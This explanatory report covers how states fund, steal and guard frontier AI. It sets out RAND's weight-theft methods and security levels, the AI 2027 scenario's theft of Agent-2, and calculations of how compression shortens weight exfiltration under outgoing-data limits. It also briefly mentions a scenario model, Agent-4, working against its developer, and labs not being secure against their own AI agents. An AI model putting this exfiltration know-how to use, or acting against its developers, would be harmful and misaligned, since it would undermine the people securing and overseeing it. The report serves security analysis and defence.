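# How states invest in, steal and protect frontier AI

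## What states want from frontier AI and how they get it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies build nearly all of them, most in the United States and China. The governments of both countries treat these models as strategic assets, as do some governments with no such company at home. These governments fund AI development, buy access to AI, try to steal it from rivals and try to stop rivals from stealing theirs.

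States want frontier AI partly for economic reasons, since almost any industry can use a system that writes software or works through a scientific problem, and partly for military ones, since such a system can also find flaws in other people's software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, finds that state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a simulated corporate network to break into. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed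 models had managed six and seven. Nobody was defending the network, so a real one would be harder to break into.

Governments are also interested in AGI (artificial general intelligence), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of Situational Awareness (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that America's spending on AGI would be wasted if China could copy the result, because a finished model is just "a large file on a computer". That is true, but the file is only one of several things worth stealing.

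### How developers make a frontier model

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, lists compute, data and algorithms as the main inputs to modern AI. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, and most of it comes from specialised chips.

Developers first gather text, pictures and code from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form a model can learn from. They then pre-train the model, which is a network of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. The model makes a prediction about a piece of the data, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds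 of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers reward the model for good answers and penalise bad ones until it behaves as they want. Finally, they add a chat window, web access and filters, and sell access to customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training produces a file of **model weights**, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers release **open-weight models**, whose weights anyone may download, and cannot recall them afterwards. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, this way in July 2026. Its file takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It would fit on one ordinary hard disk, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in about three and a half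 hours.

The research behind the model produces **algorithmic insights**, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. One famous example is the transformer, the neural network design used in most current models. These insights add up quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a given number of chips could do what had taken roughly three times as many a year earlier.

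A model's outputs can also be used to train another, usually weaker, model, which is called **distillation**. Some researchers have markedly improved a model with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Distillation alone cannot push past the best existing model, because it relies on that model's outputs, but it can spread abilities that the model's owner meant to keep. Finally, a rival might want chips and chip designs.

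### Comparing what a thief could take

The most detailed public guesses about sizes and staff numbers come from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of how a race to superhuman AI might unfold. Dean assumes that a frontier model's weights take up about 2 terabytes, and counts a leak of insights as serious if it reaches one kilobyte a month, which is fewer than 200 words. Dean puts the difference at about a million times, but the two figures actually differ by a factor of two billion.

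| Asset | Size | Where it sits | Who can reach it | What a thief still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | One or two terabytes | Servers in data centres | About 1,000 staff at a leading company, on Dean's assumption | Chips to run the model |
| Algorithmic insights | A few sentences, or tens of thousands of lines of code | Code, documents, messages, people's heads | About 1,000 staff, on Dean's assumption, and whoever overhears them | Compute, data and engineers to train a model |
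| Model outputs | From 1,000 examples upwards | Servers make them on request | Any customer | A model to train, and compute for the training |
| Chips | Tens or hundreds of thousands for a large training run | Data centres and warehouses | Owners, resellers and cloud customers | Power, buildings and software |
| Chip designs | Files | Design companies and chip factories | Engineers and suppliers | A factory able to make the chip |

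A model's weights give a thief the most value for the least further work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) listed only two other requirements for using them. One is the compute to run the model, which the report priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The other is the architecture, the layout of the network, which a thief might work out from the weights file. Running the model at scale is still expensive, however. A file the size of Kimi K3's exceeds the memory of any single AI chip, so one running copy needs several chips, and a million copies need a great many data centres. A state short of chips could therefore steal the best model in the world and get only limited use out of it.

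Model weights also lose their value over time. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a combined index of many tests, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. On that measure, a stolen copy of a newly released model is no more useful after four months than a free download. This is a good argument for the view in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, that the real danger is the theft of models that companies have built but not yet released. Weights have already leaked, though not through that kind of theft. RAND knew of one leak of a model that was then among the best in the world, and of a second leak of a model that arguably was too. The models came from Meta and the French developer Mistral.

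Stolen insights help a thief build the next model and later ones, but don't provide a model that can be run immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that uses people's ratings of answers to steer the model. Stealing it before publication would have made all of the thief's later models more useful. The thief needs compute, data and skilled engineers to exploit an insight, or a buyer who has them. An insight keeps its value until rivals discover it independently, which can take weeks or years.

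Insights are also much harder to guard than model weights. A company can lock weights on a few servers and let staff use the model without reading the file, but its researchers must discuss ideas to do their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop thought something as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through a chat at a party.

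### Invest, buy, take, deny

A state that wants frontier AI can invest in making it. Private investment is much larger than public investment. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's AI Index, puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. But public money often comes earlier. Z.ai, one of the better-known Chinese developers, began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University, a state institution (Gul, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, 2026).

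A state can buy access to frontier AI. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have capital and energy but no frontier developer, so they buy American chips and build data centres to hold them.

A state can take frontier AI from foreign developers, or let its companies take it. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling a model made by the American developer Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

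A state can also deny others access to frontier AI. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Sytsma (2026) concludes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that export controls can delay the technology's spread but may not contain it permanently. States also deny access by guarding their own laboratories against theft.

Theft leaves much less of a record than investment and purchases, which leave budgets and contracts, and most of what the public hears about it comes from somebody with a stake in the matter. How far a claim can be trusted therefore depends heavily on the kind of evidence behind it. A court finding, such as the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets, is the strongest kind because the defence has had a chance to attack the proof. An official allegation, such as Kratsios's, may rest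 on good intelligence that the government will not publish, or on weaker evidence. Company reports come from the people who hold the logs, who may also want their government to act against a competitor. Expert judgements, such as RAND's ratings of how feasible each kind of attack is, are informed opinions, not counts of actual thefts. A scenario is weaker still as evidence of what has happened, because it works out what would follow from a set of assumptions, such as Dean's thousand employees.

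### What a lead of a few months is worth

The size of the US lead over China in frontier AI depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what a user sees on a web page, and Axios reported the result under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 had failed to take full control of the target software in any of 41 hacking tasks, while the leading models succeeded in 20 on average.

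Some sources give the gap as a percentage, which makes estimates harder to compare. Caixin Global puts the performance gap at 2.7 percent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 percent. These figures can still be consistent with the estimates in months. If the best models take eight months to raise a score by 3 percent, a country eight months behind is also about 3 percent behind.

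How much eight months matters depends mostly on how much one expects AI to speed up AI research. Suppose a leading company's models make its research ten times as fast, and a rival reaches the same point three months later. In those three months the leader has done thirty months of work at the old pace. Its better models may by then have made it faster still, so the gap keeps growing. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's writers, imagines the step from there to AI far beyond human ability taking about a year, and compares arriving first to being the only country with nuclear weapons. A government that believes this has a strong reason to protect even a three-month lead, and a rival government has an equally strong reason to steal the model weights, since a successful theft closes the gap in a day.

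The usual objection to an intelligence explosion is that research needs experiments and experiments need chips, so even brilliant AI researchers would spend their time waiting for the same machines. Astral Codex Ten partly agrees, attributing about half of AI's progress since 2020 to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. On that estimate, if algorithms improved ten times faster and compute stopped growing, overall progress would be five times faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite growth of threefold a year from algorithms and fivefold from compute, which puts the algorithms' share nearer two-fifths and the overall speed-up nearer fourfold. It is unclear whether algorithms could improve ten times faster without more chips to test them on. The scenario's team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and no extra compute, and most answered "somewhat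 faster". That answer is weak support for an explosion, and the researchers were guessing about a situation none of them had been in.

Others doubt that having the best model matters most. A model changes an economy only when factories, hospitals and ministries use it, and that takes years of building, retraining and rule-making. A country that is eight months behind on models but two years ahead in using them could well come out stronger. According to Gul, American companies make moonshot attempts at AGI, while China cares more about practical applications and spreading AI through its economy. Gul also points out that a model does not have to be the best to be used. Xiaomi, a consumer electronics maker, released its first models in 2025, and within a year they carried nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires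 Endurance*, adds that even a modest advantage in coping with AI accidents could compound into a decisive one. None of this measures how much a country gains from adoption, so it only suggests that adoption deserves attention.

The two views differ on how much theft matters. If AI is about to speed up its own development, stealing one unreleased model at the right moment could matter more than years of industrial policy. If the outcome depends on adoption, a stolen model gives only a modest advantage, because comparable open-weight models come out within months anyway. Chips matter in both cases, because a country needs them to run experiments and needs even more of them to use AI across its economy.

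## The theft of Agent-2 in the AI 2027 scenario

The best-known account of a state stealing a frontier model is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025. It follows a race between American and Chinese developers month by month through 2027. In February of that year, China steals Agent-2, the most advanced American model.

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In an AI scenario he wrote in 2021, he foresaw sweeping controls on chip exports. His co-authors are Eli Lifland, who ranks first all-time in RAND's forecasting contest, Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher, and Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a story. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took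 comments from more than 100 people. The finished scenario has two endings, and the theft happens before they split.

*AI 2027* states that it aims for predictive accuracy but depicts only one of many possible futures. When it was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They also consider their forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and the theft comes just after that. In an interview for AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to come true, but that specific ones are worth working out even when any given one is unlikely.

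### From chip shortage to theft

The companies in the story are invented. OpenBrain leads in the United States, with its American rivals three to nine months behind, and DeepCent leads in China. OpenBrain builds AI mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than it would without AI. Until then, the worst a thief could do was take research secrets, but a stolen copy of Agent-1 could speed up China's research by nearly half.

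In mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. It smuggles in banned chips, buys older ones and makes its own chips, which are about three years behind the best. DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months. China's leader, who has so far preferred factories to software, commits fully to AI. The government nationalises AI research, makes the companies share what they know and starts merging the best researchers into a collective under DeepCent. It also builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, which receives more than 80 percent of the country's new AI chips.

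Pooling resources does not make up for the shortage, so Chinese intelligence plans to steal OpenBrain's model weights. Chinese spies already obtain algorithmic secrets constantly. Stealing the weights is a much bigger operation and may work only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders can steal Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk being unable to steal it.

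The authors' numbers suggest why waiting is tempting. Agent-1 adds 50 percent to the speed of research, while its successor Agent-2 triples the speed, which adds 200 percent. Waiting is therefore the better gamble unless it cuts the chance of success to less than a quarter of what it was. (This ignores the months of faster research that an early theft would have bought, and China's leaders could only guess how good the next model would be.)

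In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has Agent-2 in January 2027 and decides not to release it. The only people who know what it can do are a small team, the company's leaders, a few dozen US officials and the Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years. In February OpenBrain shows the model to the government. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but the president only adds security requirements to its defence contract. These come too late to stop China from stealing the model's weights. Early one morning, an AI system that monitors network traffic flags an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House about the theft. Russia has also been trying to steal the model, but it started too late and fails.

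The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but they do no serious immediate damage because 40 percent of China's AI computing power is now at Tianwan, cut off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, whose factories make most of America's AI chips. American military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team.

By August, DeepCent has the stolen model working and is only two months behind OpenBrain, but the theft does not win China the race. AI speeds up DeepCent's research tenfold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain, mainly because DeepCent has fewer chips. The theft matters more for its effect on American decisions, because a larger lead would have given the United States time to be careful. In the autumn, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and they ask to stop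 using it. Their opponents answer that DeepCent is just two months behind.

### The arithmetic of the transfer

Someone with administrator access helps the thieves, whether willingly, under pressure or without knowing it. AI 2027 puts the model at about 3 terabytes, which leave the data centre in about 25 pieces of about 100 gigabytes, each from a different server. Each server sends less than one gigabyte a second, while the whole site can send around 100 gigabytes a second. The whole operation takes less than two hours.

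These numbers are roughly consistent. A twenty-fifth of 3 terabytes is 120 gigabytes, which AI 2027 rounds down a little, and a piece that size takes two minutes to send at one gigabyte a second. If all 25 servers send at once, they use 25 gigabytes a second, a quarter of the site's capacity. If they send one after another, they use one percent of capacity and finish in 50 minutes. Either way, the thieves are done within two hours. But AI 2027 also says that the transfer avoids a major spike in traffic. That is doubtful if all the servers send at once, because a sudden jump of a quarter of total capacity should be visible to anyone watching the site as a whole.

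The size of the model is less certain. In the security forecast that accompanies the scenario, Dean expects frontier weights to be 8 terabytes in December 2026 and 10 in April 2027, about three times the size of Agent-2. Sending 10 terabytes one server at a time would take nearly three hours. Using a few servers at once could bring the time back under two hours, so the discrepancy does not make the theft implausible.

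Limits on outgoing data help defenders by slowing theft. At full capacity, the site could send out a 3-terabyte model in 30 seconds. With a limit of one terabyte a month, the theft would take three months, and the thieves would have to stay hidden throughout. But such a limit would inconvenience a company that trains its models across several sites.

### The security forecast

Dean's forecast explains why AI 2027 presents the theft as plausible. It applies RAND's five grades of attacker and defence separately to model weights and algorithmic secrets. Grade 3 covers crime syndicates and insiders, and grades 4 and 5 cover states. A company reaches a grade for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping an attacker of that grade from stealing them within two months. For secrets, it must limit the loss to one of the ten most useful kilobytes from the past month.

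| Date | OpenBrain, weights | OpenBrain, secrets | DeepCent, weights | DeepCent, secrets | OpenBrain staff with access to key secrets | Of these, leaking to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 200 | 1 |
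| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 | 0 |

OpenBrain is at security level 3 when China attacks, and that level is not meant to stop a state, so the theft's success is unsurprising. The main forecast is that OpenBrain will not have passed level 3 by then. Dean attributes this mostly to incentives, because through 2025 companies gain more from letting staff work freely with the weights than from locking them away. Even once the government makes security a top priority, moving from level 3 to level 5 takes about a year.

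Dean expects secrets to be harder to protect because employees can carry them out in their heads, and suggests that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might buy some. It is unclear when secrets would be fully protected, since the figures show OpenBrain at level 5 in December 2027 but Dean's text says 2028.

Two polls of security professionals stand behind some of these numbers. Twenty-seven people answered the first, at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024:

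- Twenty-one agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from a US company before 2030. Two disagreed.
- Seventeen agreed that no company would reach level 5 for its weights without government help and either a legal requirement or strong incentives. Five disagreed.
- Six agreed that the government could get a whole frontier project to level 5 in under six months if it made this its top defence priority, with more than $100 billion to spend. Fifteen disagreed.

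In the second poll, held in January 2025, ten people gave a 47 percent chance that the US government would find out about a theft of weights within a month. They gave a 33 percent chance that, if it did find out, it would urgently step in to raise security to level 5 within six months. They gave a 42 percent chance that Stargate, OpenAI's giant data centre project, or a cluster of similar size would meet level 5 before 2028. Dean raised the first and last estimates to fit the scenario's faster progress.

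The estimate for detection matters most. In the scenario, the company notices the theft the same morning, but the people Dean polled thought it slightly more likely than not that the government would still be unaware a month later. If the theft went unnoticed, there would be no retaliation, no confrontation over Taiwan and no rush to improve security, and China might get a second chance to steal.

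The failed retaliation fits the polls better. Respondents thought sabotage would extend the United States' lead by a month within three months only if American AI could handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as Chinese AI could. In Dean's figures for April 2027, OpenBrain's AI can do tasks that would take a team of five experts 24 hours, while DeepCent's can do tasks that would take the same team ten hours. OpenBrain's advantage is only 2.4 times, and Dean expects American sabotage to slow DeepCent by just 3 percent at that point.

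Both polls are small, and people who go to AI security workshops probably worry about theft more than most. Their answers are good evidence that specialists take the danger seriously, but they aren't much help in estimating how often such thefts succeed.

### What the atomic spies gained

The last column of the table is based on a historical comparison. Dean assumes that about 0.5 percent of key staff were leaking to China in 2024 and that the share peaks at one percent in 2026. The forecast describes the 2024 figure as "roughly consistent" with the share of spies among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but gives no source for the comparison.

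Five Soviet spies among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project is about the right order of magnitude. Historians have identified four at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. A fifth, George Koval, worked at other sites. Not all of them belong among the thousand, since Greenglass was a machinist, but other spies may have gone undetected. The United States never prosecuted Hall, and Seborer's name became public only in 2019.

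Respondents to the second poll put the chance of at least one spy or coerced person among 200 top researchers in a US government AI project at 51 percent, even after screening. If every researcher carries the same independent risk, that is about 0.36 percent each, not far from Dean's figure. For a Chinese project, respondents put the chance at 32 percent.

The atomic spies Fuchs and Hall described the plutonium bomb, in which explosives crush a metal core, so Soviet physicists could copy a design they knew would work. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

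But no spy could supply uranium ore, or the reactors and chemical plants that turn uranium into plutonium. The Soviet Union had to find the ore and build the plants itself. Its first production reactor started up only in 1948, three years after Fuchs had handed over the design.

Algorithmic secrets are much like those bomb plans, because a state still needs an industry to use them. Model weights are more like a finished bomb, except that the thief can copy them for free and needs chips to run them. Chips are the equivalent of uranium in *AI 2027*, where DeepCent has stolen an excellent model but still falls further behind because it has too few chips.

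### The scenario and events to December 2026

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own predictions, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. It also found that the leading US companies were zero to two months apart, instead of the predicted three to nine. The smaller gap helps thieves, who can target whichever company has the weakest security and still get a model close to the best.

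In April, FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff contributed to the scenario's timeline forecast, made its own comparison of the scenario with real events. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes several close parallels. For example, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview developed strong hacking abilities as a side effect of getting better at coding, much as Agent-1 does in the story, and Anthropic gave it to only about 40 organisations. China, however, was "noticeably absent". FutureSearch took this as evidence against a major Chinese role, but allowed that Chinese activity might not be known. The evidence is weak because a successful secret theft would also go unseen.

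By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were more positive about their own record. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the real pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. But they considered mid-2026, when China centralises its AI research in the story, more of a miss. They wrote that they would probably have heard if China had merged its AI projects and made acquiring compute a top priority, though they added that they are not China experts. They still found 12 percent a reasonable guess at China's share of compute.

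They also thought the predicted six-month gap between the United States and China was about right. One index put the gap at four months, but by that measure China should already have had a model as good as Mythos Preview, and they thought it did not.

Unlike China's leader in the story, Xi Jinping committed the country to open-source AI in a speech that July. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast episode about the speech, discussed full nationalisation as only one of three possible futures. A government that wanted to keep its best AI in a guarded compound would be unlikely to encourage companies to publish their models. The lack of centralisation also makes a later part of the plot less plausible, because American retaliation fails in the story largely because of the closed-off site at Tianwan.

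Security at American AI companies looks worse than AI 2027 predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches security level 3 during 2026. In August, the AI 2027 team judged that Anthropic and OpenAI fell short of that level because neither was secure against its own AI agents, though the team acknowledged that protection of the model weights alone might be better.

Two break-ins by friendly hackers also suggest that states could already be reading a good deal of the labs' research, though neither shows that a thief could get the weights out. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, recounts that the security start-up Hacktron got into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. In October Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, reported that testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service where its staff discuss their work. Dean had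 named Slack as a route for stealing secrets.

AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone called the automated coder, the point at which a company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecast of Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027. This shift of about two years in eight months is a reason not to take the month of the theft seriously.

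In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows things down.

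If companies train such a system soon, Lifland and colleagues think China could likely steal the training method and possibly the weights too. AI 2027 treats the theft of weights as the main event and the leak of secrets as background. Lifland and colleagues now seem more confident about the theft of secrets, which fits the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Objections

A story with this many steps is unlikely to come true as written. China has to centralise, wait, succeed, get caught and withstand the retaliation. If each step had a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it, all five together would have about a 17 percent chance. AI 2027 accepts this and asks critics to write alternatives. The theft is not a reliable forecast for February 2027. The claim that a state could steal a frontier model needs far fewer assumptions and is much more likely to be true.

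Others doubt the explosive progress that makes the theft so important. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. Both think even a 20 percent chance calls for a serious plan. If Erdil is right to doubt such an explosion, a stolen model would probably be an ordinary commercial and military loss, and its value would fade as better models came out.

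It is also odd that China steals the weights only once. After beating OpenBrain's defences, it would have good reason to try again for Agent-3 or Agent-4. AI 2027 explains that OpenBrain limits how much data can leave its data centres, so another large transfer would be hard to hide, and that progress is so fast by then that there is little time for another long operation. This is reasonable for a complete set of weights but less convincing for the results of later training, which might require a much smaller transfer if the thief already has Agent-2.

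Finally, AI 2027 makes China depend on theft. DeepCent never takes the lead through its own research, and it makes its biggest advance by stealing Agent-2's weights. Real Chinese developers have done better than this suggests, staying within months of the best American models, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat those models in one kind of coding test. AI 2027 does show DeepCent doing impressive work with few chips and puts it only six months behind before it steals the weights, although stolen research secrets may have helped it get that close. The theft matters because of its timing. If DeepCent had stayed six months behind, it would have matched Agent-2 in about July 2027, and by August OpenBrain's AI was making OpenBrain's research 25 times as fast.

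That defence works only if companies keep their best models to themselves long enough and improve them fast enough for six months to be decisive. If progress is slower, China could catch up through its own research and would have much less reason to steal.

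## Protecting model weights: RAND's five levels and the SL5 standard

In *AI 2027*, China can steal Agent-2 partly because OpenBrain has reached only the third of five security levels. Those levels come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the source of most of the vocabulary companies and officials now use for protecting weights. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 people for it: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, four people who had previously worked at such companies, six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, and two experts on insiders (people with legitimate access who help an attacker).

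The RAND report then lists the methods a thief might use to reach the weights. RAND included a method if it found a real case, usually from outside AI, if most of the experts who commented thought the method likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for cases that never became public. The evidence for a few of the most advanced methods is therefore testimony that outsiders cannot check.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

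RAND sorts 38 methods into nine categories.

| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that the maker does not know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing security altogether | 3 | Finding an extra, poorly protected copy of the weights |
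| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software the company uses |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery |

Most of these methods are familiar to any security professional, and some are cheap. One of RAND's examples is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The variety of methods is a bigger problem for defenders than any single one, because money spent on fixing software flaws, for example, does nothing to stop an attacker from bribing a technician to steal the weights.

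### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | 1 | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | 10 | Months | Up to $1 million |
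| OC4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The budgets understate what states can do, because a state can reuse a hacking tool it already owns at very little cost and may have spent decades getting access to networks and equipment. RAND put insiders and crime syndicates together in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment, although one disgruntled employee has far fewer resources than a syndicate.

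The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each grade of attacker. They saw draft scores, suggested changes and debated them at workshops. The final scores are rough summaries of expert opinion rather than calculated averages, and RAND rejected any claim that a known case contradicted. Each score describes the chance that a single operation could use the method successfully against an average technology company with only basic security. A method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them by itself.

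Eight methods scored 1 for the three lower grades (OC1 to OC3) but higher for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them. The experts mostly agreed about the lower grades but disagreed much more about states, especially about how many unknown software flaws a state has ready to use.

The scores cover single operations, so they can understate the danger from a persistent attacker. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a laboratory stops 90 percent of them, a state that makes ten independent attempts has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

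### Five levels of defence

Each security level (SL) is meant to stop attackers of the same-numbered grade and includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND assigned each measure to a level by identifying the weakest attacker who could plausibly use the method it blocks. If crime syndicates can use a method but lone professionals cannot, the measure that blocks it belongs in SL3.

SL1 is roughly what a careful small business does. Staff need more than a password to log in, they update their software fairly often, and new employees get basic security training. SL2 means applying good industry practice everywhere, but it is not designed to stop insiders. The company keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops, logs every sensitive use of them, and has outside specialists review its defences.

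At SL3, staff use the weights only through software that makes the file hard to copy, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company pays an elite outside team to attack its systems and test what a dishonest employee could do. RAND assumes that some defences will fail at this level, so it asks for two independent layers of security. SL4 needs four, and SL5 needs eight.

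At SL4, RAND calls for hardware rather than software to handle the most critical security jobs. A physical device limits how fast data can leave the site where the weights are stored. Confidential computing, a set of protections built into the chip, shields the weights from the rest of the machine even while the model is running. The company also vets its investors. At SL5, the company keeps any weights that are not serving customers on a network with no outside connection. Nobody has unsupervised physical access to them, and all hardware and software comes from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

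RAND's experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. Dean guessed that about 1,000 people had access at a leading company.

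The definitions are also loose, so two companies could both claim SL3 and mean quite different things. An SL2 system can "likely" stop most OC2 attacks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review of companies' safety policies, points out that "likely" could be replaced with a probability. Dean had to supply his own probability for the AI 2027 forecast.

### Limiting outgoing data

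RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the limit on outgoing data. Some thought it would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate use, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Each view is reasonable for a different kind of model.

The defence works because weights are enormous and text is small. Suppose a company can account for all its outgoing traffic except 100 kilobytes a second. A thief who hides in that remainder needs 30 million seconds, or about 347 days, to remove a 3-terabyte model. In general:

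days needed = file size ÷ (compression × bytes per day)

Compressing the file fourfold therefore cuts the time to about 87 days. Fourfold compression is a modest assumption, since companies often run their own models compressed two to four times. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) showed that a thief willing to spend computing power on repairing the model afterwards could shrink it by a factor of 16 to 100.

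The evidence is better for the low end of that range. A model with 1.5 billion parameters lost only 1.6 points on a general knowledge test after about 14-fold compression, which Brown and colleagues round up to 16-fold. A model with 7 billion parameters, which got much less repair training, fell from 70.5 percent to 48.5 percent after about 11-fold compression. The 100-fold figure comes from measuring how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, without a full test of what the model could still do.

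Slowing a thief down helps only if someone notices the theft or the model loses its value in the meantime. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed 0.1 percent chance of detection each day. The table applies that rate, and a rate of 1 percent, to the 3-terabyte example.

| Compression | Days needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed (0.1% daily detection) | Chance of finishing unnoticed (1% daily detection) |
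|---|---|---|---|
| None | 347 | 71% | 3% |
| 4 times | 87 | 92% | 42% |
| 16 times | 22 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 times | 3.5 | Over 99% | 97% |

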